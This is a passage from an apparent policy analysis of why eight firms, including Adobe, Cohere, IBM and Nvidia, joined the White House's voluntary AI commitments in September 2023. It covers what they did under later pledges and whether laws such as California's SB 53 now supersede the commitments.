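According to Axios, Adobe used the occasion to encourage the other new signatories to support the FAIR Act, its proposed law against AI impersonation. Cohere was still offering the government advice in March 2025, when it sent the Trump administration its ideas for a national AI plan and said it strongly supported the administration's efforts to strengthen US leadership (Cohere, 2025).

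### Customers, standing and government contracts

A firm that signed to reassure customers would probably have mentioned the pledge in its sales material, and customers might have asked about it. Salesforce came closest to promoting the pledge when it published a progress report a year later. Palantir's main page on AI ethics doesn't mention it. Gomez of Cohere talked about what would make customers comfortable, but he meant guidelines for particular uses, which the pledge lacked. A signature also couldn't help a buyer choose between Salesforce and IBM, since both had made the same promises.

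There is better evidence that some firms wanted to be associated with the companies that had signed in July. The White House called both groups "leading AI companies", although several of the eight were better known for other things. The association helped Cohere most because it was much smaller than its rivals, while IBM and Nvidia were already well known and had little need of it. In its October submission to the Senate, Cohere mentioned its signature and compared its models with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in the same opening passage.

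Winning government business is another plausible motive, particularly for Palantir, which sent the head of its US government division to the White House, and for Scale AI, which was seeking defence work. The best evidence would be a purchasing rule that favoured signatories, which the pledge did not contain, or a bid that cited the signature. Cohere came closest to linking the pledge to government sales. In the submission that advertised its signature, it also urged federal agencies to buy from newer AI companies instead of established ones, proposed pilot programmes, and asked that public bodies disclose how their purchases supported a varied industry. Still, all three firms had reasons to seek government customers regardless of the pledge.

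### Low cost, and the question of who was asked

The evidence that signing placed little burden on the firms is much stronger. The model-specific promises did not apply to anything the firms already sold, and a firm that broke a commitment faced no set penalty. When they signed, Adobe was already labelling pictures and Nvidia had already released its guardrail software. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told FedScoop in 2024 that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

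Signing required so little that a small benefit could have been enough to persuade a company, but the low burden was not itself a benefit. It also makes it harder to explain why only eight companies signed.

The answer presumably depends on whom the White House approached, and little is publicly known about that. The official who spoke to CNN (2023) described the new group only in broad terms that would also fit many companies that didn't sign. FedScoop couldn't establish whether the White House had ever asked xAI to join. No published account appears to show which of the eight were invited, which volunteered, or whether any company refused.

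Descriptions of the pledge differ on who led it. The White House said it had "secured" the commitments, while the Deccan Herald called the July round "an industry-led effort". A company that volunteers presumably expects to gain something, but one that gets a call from the White House may just find it awkward to say no. Most likely, officials asked for little and the firms saw no reason to refuse, with some also hoping to improve their reputation or win contracts. This is an inference from the timing and how little the pledge required, and a record of the invitations could disprove it.

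### Momentum, a bridge or broad promises

Axios reported that the second round showed "growing industry momentum for the voluntary standards". Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios that efforts such as the company's labelling project needed "momentum from the White House". Axios's description was fair in September, since the number of signatories had more than doubled in under eight weeks, but only Apple joined after that, ten months later. It is also doubtful how far the firms were converging on a common standard, because the September text measured each company against its own best model.

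The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI seven weeks after the ceremony. But the broader legislation didn't pass before he left office, which made "stopgap" the more accurate term. Bartz (2023) had used it in *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* because Congress had discussed AI at length and passed nothing significant.

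A year after the first round of commitments, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He was talking mainly about the firms that joined in July, but his complaint that nobody could see the results of their red-teaming applies at least as well to those that joined in September. Others told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step, because governments could arrange them faster than laws and see how possible policies worked in practice.

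Few changes can be traced to the pledge, as critics say, but it may still have had some effect. Salesforce might not have published its progress report without it. The report is a modest gain in openness, which none of the other seven firms provided.

### Early and late joiners among US utilities

The September firms also joined after an earlier group, which may affect how seriously a company takes a pledge. The best evidence comes from electric utilities. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied the Climate Challenge, a programme in which US utilities promised the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility set its own target and reported its own progress. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time. The industry hoped to avoid regulation, and the department encouraged that hope,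 writing that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

The sample contained 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, after helping to negotiate the rules. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 stayed out.

A simple comparison of emissions could mislead, since utilities that join may already differ from those that don't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho therefore first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, using features such as its size, the political pressure in its state, its trade association membership and its past spending on pollution control. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, controlling for factors such as fuel mix and plant age.

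| Group, compared with utilities that stayed out | Estimated difference in emissions rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | +0.194 | 0.223 |

A negative number means lower emissions, and the standard error shows how uncertain each estimate is. Only the estimate for early joiners is clearly different from zero. The programme as a whole had no detectable effect. Because there were so few late joiners, the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to a large increase in their emissions.

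The direction of the early joiners' result is more reliable than its size. In the paper's worked example, emissions for an average utility that joins early fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. That is a fall of about 70%, but the paper reports it as 14.1%. Some of the apparent effect of joining may also come from political pressure, which could lead a utility both to join early and to cut emissions.

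Early joiners were more visible than late ones and depended more on regulators. They had also spent more on pollution control before the programme began. Late joiners had spent less than even the utilities that never joined. By late 1996 the department was already announcing large promised cuts, so a newcomer could share the credit without adding much. Staying out also carried a risk, as when a nonprofit group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it hadn't joined.

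The AI pledge was similar in some ways. The July firms were generally more prominent in AI, four of them had met the president in May, and they later scored higher. But the September firms signed less than eight weeks after the July firms, while some utilities waited more than three years. The September firms also had their own ceremony and a revised text, which they may have helped to shape. Apple looks more like the utilities that joined late. It joined a year after the first round and scored 13%, the lowest of the 16 companies according to Wang and colleagues, although scoring closed only five months after it joined.

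A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the eight AI firms sell different things and their scores measure what they disclosed, while utilities all sell electricity and can be compared by their emissions. Wang and colleagues also scored only signatories, so they had no comparison group like the 49 utilities that stayed out. A closer test would score similar companies that never signed, before and after September 2023. Without that test, the utility result is a reason to suspect late signatories of joining for show, but it can't establish that these eight did.

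### What the firms did when other choices came up

Two further pledges in 2024 and a change of president gave the firms chances to repeat, extend or drop their promises. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments under Trump.

| Firm | Reply to FedScoop, November 2024 | Seoul commitments | Image-abuse pledge, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | No reply in the article | No | Yes |
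| Cohere | No reply in the article | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| IBM | Gave its policy views | Yes, May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia | Position unchanged | Yes, after the summit | No |
| Palantir | No reply in the article | No | No |
| Salesforce | General statement on guardrails | No | No |
| Scale AI | Intended to follow through | No | No |
| Stability AI | No reply in the article | No | No |

Of the eight September firms, only Scale AI and Nvidia promised to keep following the commitments. The seven July firms did no better. Only Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI and Amazon spoke more generally about working with the government. A promise to continue was also easy to make because nobody was checking whether the firms kept it.

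IBM answered that it wanted US policy to protect individuals without burdening companies. It opposed, for example, "mandatory third-party audits" and "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality". Yet IBM had signed a pledge that included testing by outside experts and attention to weapons risks and self-replicating models. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because an audit can cover much more than a test of one model. They suggest that IBM would voluntarily accept some things it didn't want the law to require, and that signing didn't mean it shared the July firms' worries about extreme risks.

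In the more specific Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their strongest models. Cohere and IBM signed at the summit in May 2024, and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated with new signatories in February 2025. Around that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed a framework for Cohere but none yet for Nvidia, and noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. All three firms train language models, so the promise was relevant to most of the firms that signed.

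The image-abuse pledge came exactly a year after the September signing, and it fitted duties to companies more carefully. The White House (2024) announced three for AI developers and data suppliers:

- Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl would source their datasets responsibly and guard them against sexual abuse images.
- All of them except Common Crawl would repeatedly test their models to prevent such output.
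- The same five would remove nude images from training data where this suited the model's purpose.

Common Crawl collects web pages that others use to train their models, so it took on only the commitment about data. Payment companies had separate tasks, such as cutting off businesses that sell abuse images.

Some companies didn't sign even though the commitments were better tailored to them. Stability AI, whose image models were the most relevant of the eight, didn't sign, although it had joined a separate child-safety programme. Scale AI could have taken on the duty for data suppliers but didn't. Cohere did sign, even though its flagship model generated only text. This is consistent with Cohere valuing an appearance beside Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but it may also have wanted to keep such material out of its training data.

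### Has regulation replaced the pledge?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The companies had made the pledge in their own names, so the revocation didn't cancel it, but it removed the main rules that the pledge was supposed to lead to. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), which compares environmental agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, found that companies carry out such agreements when regulators can commit credibly to the goals, and that divided political power makes credible commitment harder. Biden's officials had the same difficulty because they couldn't guarantee a law from Congress or bind the next president.

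The firms continued their safety work anyway. Cohere published its framework in February 2025, and Nvidia's framework and IBM's bug bounty for Granite followed that year. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals had told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas. The later work suggests that the firms cared about more than pleasing one administration. But it isn't good evidence that the pledge caused the work, because the Seoul commitments, customers and foreign rules also gave the firms reasons to do it.

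Under the pledge, companies "intend" to follow it until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The obvious American candidates for such regulations are two state laws, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. This threshold is the same for every developer, which makes it closer to the July scope clause than to the September one.

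Most of the eight probably fall outside these laws. IBM meets the revenue threshold, but the final training run for Granite 3.0 8B used less than a hundredth of the computing required. Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI don't become frontier developers by building on another company's model. Adobe's image models and the models of Cohere and Stability AI are also unlikely to reach the computing threshold, although a larger training run could change that.

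Nvidia is the closest case. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with 550 billion parameters, the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, would therefore cross the line after about 30 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need more tokens. Nvidia is also building a larger model for its new Nemotron 4 family, which BNN Bloomberg put at one trillion parameters (the older Nemotron-4 340B is a different model). A model of that size could cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens if it also used every parameter.

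Even when the laws cover a company, they overlap with only part of the pledge. SB 53 covers severe risks, public safety frameworks and the security of unreleased weights, but it doesn't require a company to watermark pictures or study discrimination. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and the White House text doesn't specify whose regulations would end the pledge. Still, the White House is very unlikely to have meant American promises to lapse because of a European law.

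The clause also leaves open whether a regulation must apply to the company that made the promise. It would be odd if Adobe could stop labelling pictures because California had begun to regulate OpenAI's largest models. The more sensible reading is that the regulation must apply to the company itself, in which case the promises still stand for most of the eight.
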